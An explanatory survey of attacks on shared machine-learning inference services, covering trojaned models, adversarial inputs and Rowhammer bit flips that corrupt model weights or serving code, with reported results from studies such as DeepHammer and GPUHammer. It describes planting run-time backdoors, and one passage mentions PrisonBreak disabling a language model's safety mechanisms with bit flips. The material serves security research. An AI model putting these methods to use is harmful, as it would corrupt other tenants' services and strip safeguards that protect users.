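# Attacks on the integrity of shared machine-learning inference services: corrupted parameters, adversarial inputs and trojaned models

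## What is a shared inference service, and where can its answers be corrupted?

An inference service is a trained machine-learning model that answers customers' requests over a network. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and gets back the model's output. This is called machine learning as a service (MLaaS), and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it. Providers often put several customers on the same hardware, because one customer's occasional requests would leave a processor idle most of the time. Customers whose programs or data share hardware are called tenants, and they usually do not know who the other tenants are.

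An attacker can corrupt the service's answers by tampering with the model before the company deploys it, with the copy of the model in the machine's memory, or with the input. Each requires a different kind of access, which is easiest to see by following one request through the service.

### From model file to answer

For example, a company might host an image classifier in the cloud. A mapping firm sends the classifier street photographs, and it names the road sign in each.

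The company first needs a model file. It can train a model itself, but training takes a lot of computation and data, so developers often start from pre-trained models that third parties release, as Yao, Rakin and Fan observed in *DeepHammer* (2020). The file holds the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers learned in training that, together with the input, determine the output. ResNet-50, an image classifier that Yao and colleagues studied, has about 23 million parameters. Many services run a quantised model, which saves memory and energy by storing its parameters as small integers, commonly of 8 bits, instead of floating-point numbers.

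The server copies the model's parameters from storage into memory, waits for queries and passes each one to the processor. *BridgeHammer* (2026), a study of attacks on machines whose main processor and graphics processor share one memory, describes this as the usual sequence. When the mapping firm's photograph arrives, the processor combines its pixel values with the parameters, layer by layer, to compute a score for every kind of sign. The service returns the label with the highest score, say "stop".

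In symbols:

$$y = f(x; \theta)$$

Here x is the input, θ is the full set of parameters, f is the computation that the model's architecture defines, and y is the output. Each request has a new x, while θ stays in memory between requests, possibly for weeks. A change to θ can therefore affect every later answer to every customer, whereas a change to x affects one answer.

### Three points of attack

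A trojaned, or backdoored, model is one whose θ an attacker altered before deployment so that it behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. If trojaned, the road-sign classifier would pass the company's ordinary tests but report a speed limit whenever a stop sign has a small yellow square on it.

Parameter corruption after deployment means flipping bits of a clean θ in the machine's memory while the service runs. The model file on disk stays the same, but the classifier starts mislabeling signs it used to name correctly, no matter who sends the photograph.

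An adversarial input is an x crafted to make an unaltered model give a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might change a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it as a speed limit sign. The classifier still labels everyone else's photographs correctly.

A trojan's trigger and an adversarial input can look much alike. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on real road signs to mislead a classifier. The pattern exploited weaknesses in a model that nobody had tampered with. The yellow square, by contrast, works only because somebody planted a response to it in θ.

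### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

All three attacks target integrity. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, an integrity attack forces a system to perform badly at its purpose and produce outputs that suit the attacker. Confidentiality, which NIST covers under privacy, concerns leaks of the training data, the architecture or θ. Availability concerns whether customers get timely and reliable access to the service. If a competitor copies θ, the road-sign company loses a secret, but its answers are as good as before.

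The line between integrity and availability attacks is not perfectly sharp. Some attackers want a chosen error on chosen inputs, while others want a general loss of accuracy on legitimate inputs. A classifier that guesses at random is about as useful to the mapping firm as one that is offline, and NIST lists control of a model's parameters among the means of attacking availability. But the damaged service still answers on time and appears to work normally, so the customer may keep relying on it, which is an integrity problem.

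A breach of confidentiality can also help an attacker breach integrity. Yao and colleagues assumed an attacker who already knew θ, either because the company had deployed a public model or because the attacker had recovered a private one through a side channel, which leaks information through physical traces such as power consumption.

### Four attackers

A customer of the service can choose the input x and see the output y, which NIST calls query access. The customer normally works black-box, without knowing the model's architecture or parameters. But if the company has deployed a public model, the customer can download a copy and prepare a white-box attack, with full knowledge of both. Anyone writing a threat model therefore has to specify the attacker's knowledge separately from the attacker's access.

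The co-located tenant runs ordinary, unprivileged code on the machine that holds the victim's model, and researchers assume it has few other abilities. In *JITterFlip* (2026), a study of attacks on services that run large language models, the tenant cannot read or write the victim's memory, modify the model files or directly control the requests that reach the victim. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, also assume a clean model from a trusted source and a platform with up-to-date software. Their attacker knows the architecture but not the parameter values, which is partial knowledge that NIST calls grey-box. The tenant can still exploit physical closeness, because its data and the victim's are in the same memory chips. The attacker must first get onto the victim's machine, which Abumandour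 and colleagues assume is feasible, based on earlier work.

The model's publisher supplies θ. The publisher may be the organisation that trained the model, a contractor the company hired to train it, or someone who uploaded an altered copy of a well-known model under a plausible name. The publisher needs no access to the service afterwards, but someone must still send an input containing the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over data both in training and in use. In the road-sign case, control over the input is easy to get. The publisher sticks a yellow square on a stop sign, and the mapping firm photographs the sign and sends the image to the service, unaware of the trigger.

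The insider is an employee or contractor of the company or the cloud provider who has legitimate privileges on the machines. With enough privileges, an insider can swap the model file or overwrite θ in memory directly, without needing a hardware fault. Yao and colleagues use the term "internal adversaries" differently, for attackers that exploit faults inside the hardware, as opposed to "external" ones that work through inputs. Their threat model excludes privileged attackers, since it assumes that the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a computer into virtual machines) are benign.

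### Memory rows, refresh and Rowhammer

The co-located tenant mainly exploits a physical weakness of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip must activate a whole row to read any part of it. Because the charge leaks away, the hardware refreshes every row on a fixed cycle, at least once every 16 or 32 milliseconds in the kind of graphics memory examined in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). Activating one row many times in quick succession makes cells in the adjacent rows leak faster, and a cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh changes its value. This fault, called Rowhammer, gets past the operating system's barriers between processes because the attacker's program accesses only its own memory, while the damage appears in an adjacent row that may belong to someone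 else.

The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as chips have shrunk, from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in later DDR4, according to tests that Lin and colleagues cite. An attacker still cannot flip just any bit, because the weak cells are sparse and their positions differ from chip to chip. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have circumvented these on DDR4 and on some DDR5 modules. Some machines also have ECC (error-correcting code), extra stored bits that let the memory hardware correct or detect some flips. A flip in θ lasts only until the server restarts and reloads the model file.

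### How tenants come to share memory

Rowhammer works only if the attacker's data and the victim's data are in neighbouring memory rows. Whether that can happen depends on how the provider divides its machines, above all its GPUs, the graphics processors that do much of the inference computation.

The simplest arrangement gives each customer a whole GPU, so no other customer's data is in that GPU's memory while they use it. This is the default in Kubernetes, the software that many providers use to place customers' programs on machines. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* calls it inefficient for workloads that need only part of the GPU.

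A provider can also partition a GPU in hardware. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) mode splits one GPU into as many as seven instances (NVIDIA, 2025). Each instance has its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks, memory controllers and address lines. On a 40 GB A100, the smallest instance gets 5 GB of memory and a seventh of the computing units.

A time-sliced GPU runs several tenants' programs in turn while their data stay in its memory. Vendors describe the isolation between these programs differently. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that there is no memory or fault isolation. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* says there is no memory or compute isolation, and Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* describes shared memory "without strict isolation". Google Cloud, however, says that time-sharing isolates address spaces in software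 but does not limit how much memory each program takes.

These accounts are probably compatible. Isolated address spaces keep one program from reading or writing another's data by ordinary instructions, but they do not determine which physical rows hold the data, and Rowhammer depends on those rows. Lin and colleagues write that time-slicing in the cloud can put two tenants' data in the same memory bank, the block of rows within which their attack works. They assume that ECC is off.

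Time-slicing also suits small services. AWS suggests it for inference services that idle between requests, as the road-sign classifier does when demand is low, while Google Cloud gives inference as an example of work that suits a hardware-partitioned GPU. A provider can combine the two by time-slicing a single MIG instance, but the tenants of that instance then share its memory.

Virtual machines add a second layer. A hypervisor can run several of them on one host, each with its own operating system, and give each a whole GPU, a partition of one or a time slice. A customer with a GPU to itself may still share the host's main memory modules with other customers' virtual machines. This matters because some of what determines an answer is outside the GPU. *JITterFlip* concerns a service that computes on a GPU, but the attack targets control code in the main processor's memory. The classifiers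 that Yao and colleagues attacked ran entirely on an ordinary processor.

### Where the three-way contrast comes from

Hardware-security researchers developed the division into trojaned models, corrupted parameters and adversarial inputs in papers where they had to explain what was new about their attacks. This may have to do with how the neighbouring field defined its scope, since NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that host models to traditional cybersecurity.

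In *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues flipped selected bits of quantised classifiers in memory until the classifiers' accuracy was close to that of random guessing. They distinguish this attack from trojaning, in which the attacker hides a payload in a model and redistributes the altered model to victims, because theirs begins after the victim has deployed a model. They also distinguish it from adversarial inputs, which make a model fail on the crafted inputs themselves, because their attack lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

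*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast for FrameFlip, an attack that ruins a service's answers by flipping one bit. It says that training-phase attacks breach the integrity of the model, adversarial inputs breach the integrity of the data, and hardware faults breach the integrity of the model at a later stage. It concludes that countermeasures applied before deployment do not help against hardware faults. If the road-sign company tests its classifier, scans it for trojans and verifies the file, it learns something about θ as it is that day, but nothing about the copy that will be in memory next week. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of trojans planted using Rowhammer, makes the same point about cleaning training data and inspecting models.

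The argument holds for checks but not for all countermeasures, because a company can also harden a model before deployment, for example by quantising it. Yao and colleagues found that a single bit flip in a quantised model caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time.

The contrast by effect holds up less well than the contrast by timing. It was accurate for DeepHammer's own attack, but later bit-flip attacks have other effects. Abumandour and colleagues distinguish untargeted bit-flip attacks, which reduce accuracy overall, from targeted ones, which make the model fail on specific inputs and keep its accuracy on the rest. *BridgeHammer* and *ROBBIN* both use Rowhammer to add a trigger to a clean model while it is running. This creates a run-time trojan, and the model behaves like a trojaned one although its publisher did nothing wrong. An operator who finds that only certain photographs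 are misclassified therefore cannot rule out a fault in memory.

FrameFlip does not fit the scheme neatly, because it leaves θ untouched. Li and colleagues flipped a bit in a shared library of linear-algebra routines that machine-learning software calls, which alters f in y = f(x; θ). Like an attacker who corrupts parameters, theirs must be on the victim's machine and exploit the same fault in its memory, but needs no knowledge of the model. Checking the parameters in memory would not detect the attack, because they are all still correct.

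## How much damage can a few changed bits do to a model?

Neural networks usually tolerate small errors in their parameters. Developers can delete many of a network's weights or round them to fewer digits with only a small loss of accuracy. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, cite an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. However, they showed that a single flipped bit can ruin a model of the same kind. The damage depends on how far the flip moves the parameter, which in turn depends on the format in which the computer stores it.

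### How far one flip can move a parameter

Computers usually store a model's parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits give the exponent and 23 bits give the fraction. For example, 0.15625 is stored as 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping the middle bit of the fraction changes this number only in the fifth decimal place, but flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷.

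The jump follows from the way the format stores exponents. It adds 127 to each exponent to avoid storing negative numbers, so −3 is stored as 124. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so changing it from 0 to 1 raises the stored value to 252, which represents an exponent of 125. Nearly all the parameters of a trained network lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is 0, so the same flip multiplies a typical parameter by 2¹²⁸.

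In a quantised model, each weight w is an integer q times a step size s that many weights share:

$$w = s \times q, \qquad -128 \le q \le 127$$

Suppose a model stores each weight as an 8-bit signed integer multiplied by a step size s of 0.01, so a weight of 0.05 is stored as 5. In two's complement, the usual code for signed integers, the top bit counts for −128. Flipping it turns 5 into −123 and the weight into −1.23, which has the wrong sign and about 25 times the original magnitude. Flipping bit k changes a weight by s × 2ᵏ, and k is at most 7 in an 8-bit number, so with this step size no single flip can change a weight by more than 1.28.

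| Format | Weight before | Flipped bit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.15625 | middle of the fraction | about 0.156258 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.15625 | top of the exponent | about 5 × 10³⁷ |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | 0.05 | lowest | 0.04 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | 0.05 | top | −1.23 |

### One flip in a floating-point model

Hong and colleagues flipped bits in 19 image classifiers, one bit at a time, and measured the relative accuracy drop (RAD):

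$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

If the road-sign classifier named 90% of signs correctly before a bit flip and 72% afterwards, its relative accuracy drop would be 0.2. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits caused a drop of more than 0.1. They called this general loss of accuracy on legitimate inputs "indiscriminate damage".

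Researchers tested every bit of every parameter in eight small models that read handwritten digits. The same test on VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the five largest classifiers they drew 20,000 parameters at random and flipped only the top exponent bit. This probably undercounts the vulnerable parameters. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every model had at least one parameter where flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy.

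The share is close to half because of the parameters' signs. Most of these networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A huge positive weight produces a huge value that overwhelms every other signal in the rest of the network, but a huge negative weight usually produces a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. When Hong and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an activation function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. They also found that only flips from 0 to 1 did damage, because a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks a parameter that was already small.

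How much an attacker can gain from this depends on how well they can control which bits flip. Hong and colleagues distinguish a surgical attacker, who can flip a chosen bit, from a blind attacker, who cannot control where flips land. A surgical attacker who knows nothing about the model can still flip the top exponent bit of some parameter, which would succeed about 42% of the time on VGG16. A blind attacker's flip is equally likely to hit any of a parameter's 32 bits, so its chance of success is about 42% divided by 32, or 1.3%.

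To estimate what this means in practice, they simulated Rowhammer using a published database of bit flips that other researchers had observed in 12 memory setups. They had first attacked a physical machine but decided that results from their own memory chips would not generalise. The simulated surgical attacker, who knew the model, had to hammer a median of 64 memory rows (range 4 to 4,679) to find a weak cell in a usable position, which would take seconds to minutes. To bring the victim's data to that cell, the attacker also relied on memory deduplication, in which a host merges identical memory pages from different customers.

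The simulated blind attacker made up to 300 attempts per run against VGG16, with 25 runs for each memory setup. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1. On the most vulnerable setup, 24 of the 25 runs did so. On another, only 1 did, although a single bit flip in that run destroyed more than 99.9% of the model's accuracy. The victim's program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs across all setups. These figures probably overstate the blind attacker's success, because the simulation confined all flips to the victim program's memory. On a real machine, some would land in other programs or in the operating system.

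When Hong and colleagues converted one of their digit classifiers to 8-bit integers, its share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49% to zero. Many services already run quantised models for other reasons, so they seemed to be protected against single bit flips. The next question was whether several flips together could still damage a quantised model.

### Choosing bits with gradients

An attacker who wants to ruin a quantised model with few flips faces an optimisation problem:

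$$\max_{\theta'} \; L\big(f(x;\theta'),\,t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\theta,\theta') \le k$$

Here x is a batch of sample inputs, t is their correct labels, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from those labels. The attacker looks for altered parameters θ′ that make the loss as large as possible. The function d counts the bits in which θ′ differs from the original θ, and k is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip. This limit is low because every flip requires a weak memory cell in the right place, and hammering takes time.

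Trying all combinations is hopeless. The 8-bit version of ResNet-50 has about 184 million bits and 17 quadrillion pairs of bits. Gradients narrow the search. The gradient records, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The standard training procedure, backpropagation, computes all these rates in one pass through the network. Since the attacker knows how far each flip would move a weight, the effect of a flip is roughly

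$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

The attacker uses gradients, which training uses to lower the loss, to estimate which bit flips would raise it most. These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and flipping a high-order bit changes a weight a lot, so the attacker still has to test the best candidates.

In *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues combined both steps. Their program ranked the bits in each layer by gradient, tried the top candidates on a copy of the model, and kept the most damaging flip that the target memory could produce. It then recomputed the gradients with that flip in place before searching for the next one, so each new flip built on the earlier ones.

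Random bit flips usually do much less damage than chosen ones. Seven times out of eight, a random flip in an 8-bit weight misses the top bit. Each neuron also adds up many products of weights and inputs, so even a flip in the top bit may hardly change the total, and errors in different places partly cancel. When Yao and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in a quantised ResNet-20, a small image classifier, its accuracy fell by less than 1%. Flipping 21 chosen bits reduced it from 90.7% to 10.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

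They attacked 12 networks on four datasets, three of images and one of spoken commands, and brought all 12 to about the level of guessing with between 2 and 24 flips. Some of their results were:

| Network | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | photographs, 1,000 classes | 72.0% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 2 |
| VGG-11 | small images, 10 classes | 89.4% | 10.3% | 10% | 3 |
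| VGG-11 | spoken commands, 12 classes | 96.4% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 5 |
| ResNet-50 | photographs, 1,000 classes | 75.6% | 0.17% | 0.1% | 23 |
| ResNet-18 | photographs, 1,000 classes | 69.5% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 24 |

Size alone does not explain these differences. MobileNet-V2 needed 2 flips and ResNet-50 needed 23, although both do the same task. Yao and colleagues suspect that ResNets need more flips because of their shortcut connections, which carry values past some of the layers. The damaging bits also clustered in the first and last few layers. An error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network, and an error near the end changes the answer directly.

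Unlike *Terminal Brain Damage*, *DeepHammer* flipped bits in real hardware, a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. Scanning one of the memory's 16 banks for weak cells took about five hours, but the attack took less than ten minutes after that. The memory was very weak, with about 600,000 flippable bits. To see how much this mattered, Yao and colleagues repeated the search on four networks with a random 0.1% of those bits. The accuracy of two networks still fell to the level of guessing, but that of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 did not. The attack also had to be precise, since extra, unplanned flips made it less damaging.

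The attack's strongest assumption is that the attacker knows every parameter of the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, call this unrealistic because companies keep weights confidential and no known attack recovers them in full. The objection is fair for a model trained from scratch, but many companies take a public model and retrain only its last layers for their own task. Hong and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier and a flower classifier this way, using floating-point models. All the vulnerable parameters in the untouched layers, and more than half of those in the retrained layers, were also vulnerable in the public model. If the road-sign company did the same, an attacker could study most of its model without seeing the private part.

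### The parameters that quantisation leaves exposed

Later attacks exploit the few parameters that a quantised model does not store in 8 bits, so the attacker no longer needs to know the weights. Developers keep these parameters at high precision because rounding them would reduce accuracy too much. In image classifiers they include the biases, which are constants added to a layer's outputs. In language models they include the normalisation weights, which rescale values inside the network.

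In the classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues studied, each bias was a 32-bit integer. Flipping bit k still changes the number by s × 2ᵏ, but k can be as high as 31. The network adds each bias to every output of one channel (one of the feature maps that a layer computes), so flipping a high bit pushes the whole channel to its upper or lower limit on every input. Across six classifiers, the researchers found that the squared change in the model's output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical group of biases as for a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights.

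The 8-bit weights contain between 90.3% and 99.8% of these classifiers' parameter bits, so a random flip almost always lands where it does no harm. This explains why Yao and colleagues found that 99% of single flips had no observable effect, even though the models had very fragile parts. Quantisation protects a model against scattered flips, but much less against an attacker who knows which small parts to target.

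Abumandour and colleagues used this to build CoarseHammer, an attack that targets the high-precision parameters and accepts a flip in any of their bits. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but needs no parameter values, gradients or test data. In simulations where every attempted flip succeeded, 32 or fewer flips reduced each of the six classifiers to chance accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs. They define chance accuracy as the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

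Accepting any bit also makes the attack much easier to carry out in real memory. Memory comes in pages, usually of 4 KiB, and to flip one particular bit the attacker needs a page with a weak cell at exactly the same position. If the attacker has tested m pages, and each cell is weak with probability p, the expected number of suitable pages is m × p. One gibibyte holds 262,144 pages. On a very robust module with one weak cell per 100 million, m × p is 0.0026, so the attacker has about a 0.26% chance of finding a match. If any of n bits in the page will do, the chance of at least one match is

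$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{mn}$$

With 1,000 acceptable bits, the chance is about 93%. For the six classifiers, Abumandour and colleagues calculated chances of at least 94.8% on such a module, compared with roughly 10⁻¹¹³ for placing 28 bits chosen in advance.

The second figure exaggerates the contrast, because a search like DeepHammer's can be tailored to the weak cells available. Most modules also have a far higher share of flippable bits than this one. Earlier tests on 40 DDR4 modules found between 0.11 and 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33. But when Abumandour and colleagues simulated both attacks on the robust module, DeepHammer never reduced a model's accuracy to chance, while CoarseHammer did so in up to 84% of runs.

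### Wrong answers on chosen inputs

Indiscriminate damage is easy to notice. If the road-sign classifier labels every photograph "yield", the mapping firm will probably complain the same day. An attacker may therefore prefer an error that only a few inputs trigger.

Yao and colleagues found by accident that their attack made a model put almost every input into a single class rather than guess at random. They could choose the class by using sample inputs from it in the bit search. With 18 flips, they made ResNet-20 put 99.63% of all test images into one chosen class. This method doesn't let the attacker choose which inputs are misclassified.

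Chen and colleagues describe T-BFA, a targeted attack from 2022 that searches for bit flips that push chosen inputs towards the wrong label while keeping the loss on all other inputs low. These two goals conflict. The attacker needs as much knowledge as DeepHammer requires, including the weights, and must be able to read the victim's model file.

An attacker can target a single image. Hong and colleagues took a sample from each class and looked for single-bit flips that would move it to a chosen wrong class while lowering the model's overall accuracy by less than 5% in relative terms. In a floating-point version of AlexNet with 2.5 million parameters, flipping a bit in any of about 8,000 parameters could do this for the easiest pair of classes, while nearly 1.2 million parameters were vulnerable to indiscriminate damage. Targeted errors are therefore harder to produce, but an attacker who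 knows the model and can choose which bit to flip needs only one suitable parameter.

None of these attacks uses a trigger, so the attacker must decide before flipping the bits which inputs the model will misread. For the road-sign classifier, that could be one particular photograph of a stop sign, or perhaps all stop signs. A run-time trojan also starts with flipped bits, but it lets the attacker choose the inputs afterwards by adding the trigger to them.

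### Flips in the program instead of the weights

The code that computes f in y = f(x; θ) is also stored as bits in memory. The small step size of an 8-bit weight limits how much a flipped bit can change it, but program instructions have no similar limit. If a flip reverses a conditional branch, where the program chooses between two paths, the program can skip or garble a computation that involves thousands of weights.

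FrameFlip attacks a shared linear-algebra library and works on models that the attacker knows nothing about. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's work, so a fault in the library's matrix-multiplication routine ruins the answers of any model that calls it. FrameFlip's developers found their target by testing every conditional branch in that routine, according to *JITterFlip*.

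Chen and colleagues studied models compiled into stand-alone programs. Ordinarily, a framework such as PyTorch reads a description of the network and calls general-purpose routines to run it. A deep-learning compiler instead translates the network into machine code for a particular processor, so the architecture becomes part of the program's instructions. The researchers found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program in 16 programs from two widely used compilers.

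Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim model's architecture but not its weights. The attacker compiles several models with the same architecture but different weights and looks for bits that cause damage in all of them, since these are likely to damage the victim too. About 70% of the bits selected this way were damaging, compared with 2% without the method. On DDR4 memory, it took an average of 1.4 flips to reduce a classifier to random guessing, and 71% of the attacks succeeded with a single flip. Quantised models were no safer than the others.

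A practical drawback of attacking code is that the attacker must flip exactly the right bit. Abumandour and colleagues point out that a stray flip in a system-wide library can also corrupt other programs that use it. An attack like FrameFlip could therefore be noticed sooner than one that flips bits in a model's own weights.

### Simulated flips in language models

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 moved from classifiers to large language models. In many of these studies, researchers flipped bits in software, as if an attacker could flip any bit. This shows how sensitive a model is to changed bits, but not whether an attacker could change them in a real machine.

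*SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen bit flip can reduce a language model's accuracy to near zero. The result holds for several models and number formats. This seems surprising because DeepHammer needed up to 24 flips for much smaller networks. Abumandour and colleagues note that the *SBFA* search also covers high-precision biases and normalisation weights, which may partly explain the difference. But *SBFA* found critical bits in many layers and types of parameter, so the exposed high-precision parameters are probably not the only reason.

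A language model that has lost its accuracy often writes gibberish, which reveals the attack. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by choosing bit flips that make the model less likely to produce the key words of a correct answer. Earlier attacks chose flips that raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which tends to make the output unnatural. A model damaged by SilentStriker does worse at its tasks but still writes fluently. This may be more dangerous for a customer than gibberish, because a fluent wrong answer is easier to believe.

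Other attacks are designed to cause particular behaviour. *TFL* (2026) describes an attack that makes a language model produce outputs the attacker chooses. It also describes PrisonBreak, which disables a model's safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 bit flips, so that the model will generate harmful content. An accuracy test might not reveal this change, because the model may answer ordinary questions as well as before.

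Bit flips can also corrupt the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far while a language model writes an answer. If several requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, the server can compute that part once and reuse the results. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) simulated single flips in shared blocks of this cache. The damage reaches only the requests that share the corrupted block, whereas a flipped weight is present in the computation for every customer.

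Abumandour and colleagues simulated their attack on four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where chance is 25%. Flipping up to 64 bits in only the high-precision parameters reduced each model to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. Flipping the same number of bits at random across all the parameters did so in at most 12.5% of runs. Random flips rarely hit the high-precision parameters because more than 99.96% of the models' parameter bits are in the 8-bit weights.

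### Flips in real memory

Abumandour and colleagues then ran the attack on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and memory with a built-in defence against Rowhammer. The language models had scored between 56.5% and 63.3% on MMLU, and their median score fell to 25.0%. On average, about 65 flips landed in the targeted parameters each time a model was loaded, far more than the simulations had needed. None of the language models crashed. The classifiers were slightly harder to ruin. ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%, which was still above the 11.2% that counted as chance.

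These models were small by current standards, and their parameters were in main memory. Large services usually keep a language model's parameters in GPU memory, where attackers can also flip bits but face different obstacles. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* lists PrisonBreak among the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

*JITterFlip* bypassed the GPU and attacked the software that directs it. Many services use just-in-time compilation, in which the server translates parts of the model's computation into fast code while it runs and keeps that code for later requests. The main processor decides which piece of code to use and sends the work to the GPU. The researchers ranked 36,861 conditional branches in this decision-making software and tested the 20 most promising for each of two effects. They found 5 branches where a flip corrupted the output and 10 where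 it slowed the service down. Twenty branches picked at random yielded none, and neither did repeated random draws.

They then used Rowhammer to flip such bits on a machine with DDR4 memory, no ECC and one GPU. A single flip multiplied the perplexity of the four language models on this machine, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, by between 287 and 7.2 million, and the models produced gibberish such as endless repetitions of "the". The attacker needs no information about the model but must know which version of the compiler software the victim runs, since an update can move the vulnerable branches. The researchers did not test the attack on machines with ECC or DDR5 memory.

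The bit flips that caused delays harmed availability but not integrity. The answers stayed word for word the same, but requests that normally took about one second took between 76 and 107 seconds. Anyone monitoring response times would see the problem at once, but checking the outputs would not reveal it.

Flipping bits in a model's parameters can also raise a service's running costs. The BitHydra attack (2025) makes a language model less likely to produce the marker that ends its answer, so it keeps generating text the customer does not need. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses flips to start endless generation loops in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each piece of text. The provider pays for the extra computation, and other customers may have to wait for the hardware it occupies.

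## Can one tenant change another tenant's model in memory?

One tenant can change another tenant's model in memory, at least in the laboratory. In 2025, Lin and colleagues ran an unprivileged program on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud providers also rent out. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped one bit in an image classifier that another program had loaded onto the same card, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. An earlier attack, DeepHammer, had ruined classifiers in a computer's main memory, but GPUHammer was the first to do so on a GPU, where most inference runs.

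### The conditions for a successful attack

Suppose the road-sign company runs its classifier on a rented GPU, and another customer of the same cloud wants to corrupt the classifier's weights. To succeed, the attacker must share physical memory with the company and be allowed to run code there. The weights must be stored in weak memory cells, and those cells must flip in a harmful direction. All of this has to happen before the company reloads the model.

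On many rented GPUs, tenants do not share memory in the way the attack requires. MIG partitioning gives each tenant separate memory channels, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues concluded that both arrangements prevent GPUHammer by keeping two tenants' data out of the same memory bank, a protection that time-slicing does not provide.

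GPUHammer needs no special privileges, only permission to run code, which tenants already pay for. Schedulers for time-sliced GPUs typically give each tenant 250 milliseconds at a time, long enough to flip a bit. A customer who can only upload photographs to the classifier cannot run code on its GPU, so they cannot use this attack.

Weak cells are common in some cards and apparently absent in others. An attacker can look for them by hammering rows in their own memory and checking which bits change. Because weak cells differ from chip to chip, the attacker has to search the same card that will hold the victim's model. If the provider moves the attacker to another card, the attacker has to search again.

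Getting the victim's weights onto a weak cell is the most demanding condition in GPUHammer. The paper assumes that programs on the card get their memory through the RAPIDS Memory Manager, which is popular in machine learning and reuses freed memory immediately. The attacker occupies a large area of memory, then frees the piece with the weak cell just before the victim requests space, so the attacker must already be on the card when the classifier loads. NVIDIA's standard allocation routine takes longer to reuse freed memory, and GPUHammer leaves attacks on it for future work.

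The direction of a bit flip matters because a given memory cell tends to flip only one way, and Hong and colleagues found that only flips from 0 to 1 seriously damage floating-point weights.

Time is a smaller obstacle. Finding weak cells can take hours or days, but the attacker can do this before the victim arrives, and the final hammering is quick. Restarting the server restores the correct weights, but the weak cell remains, so the attacker can try again.

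### GPUHammer's eight bit flips

Lin and colleagues hammered four of the A6000's memory banks for about 30 hours each, with ECC off, and found eight bit flips. They then attacked five image classifiers whose weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one sign bit, five exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, which turns 0.15625 into 10,240.

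Two of the eight flips hit this bit. Either one reduced the accuracy of all five classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Two other flips hit the fraction and had almost no effect. In tests with 32-bit weights, no flip hit the top exponent bit, so the damage was limited.

The accuracy figures are from the most damaging of 50 attempts per model, which together took about half an hour. Each attempt shifted the victim's data in memory so that a different weight lay on the weak cell. For one of the flips, the average relative accuracy drop exceeded 99% after eight attempts. An attacker could probably not repeat the attempt as freely on a live service, because a model normally stays where the server loaded it until the next restart.

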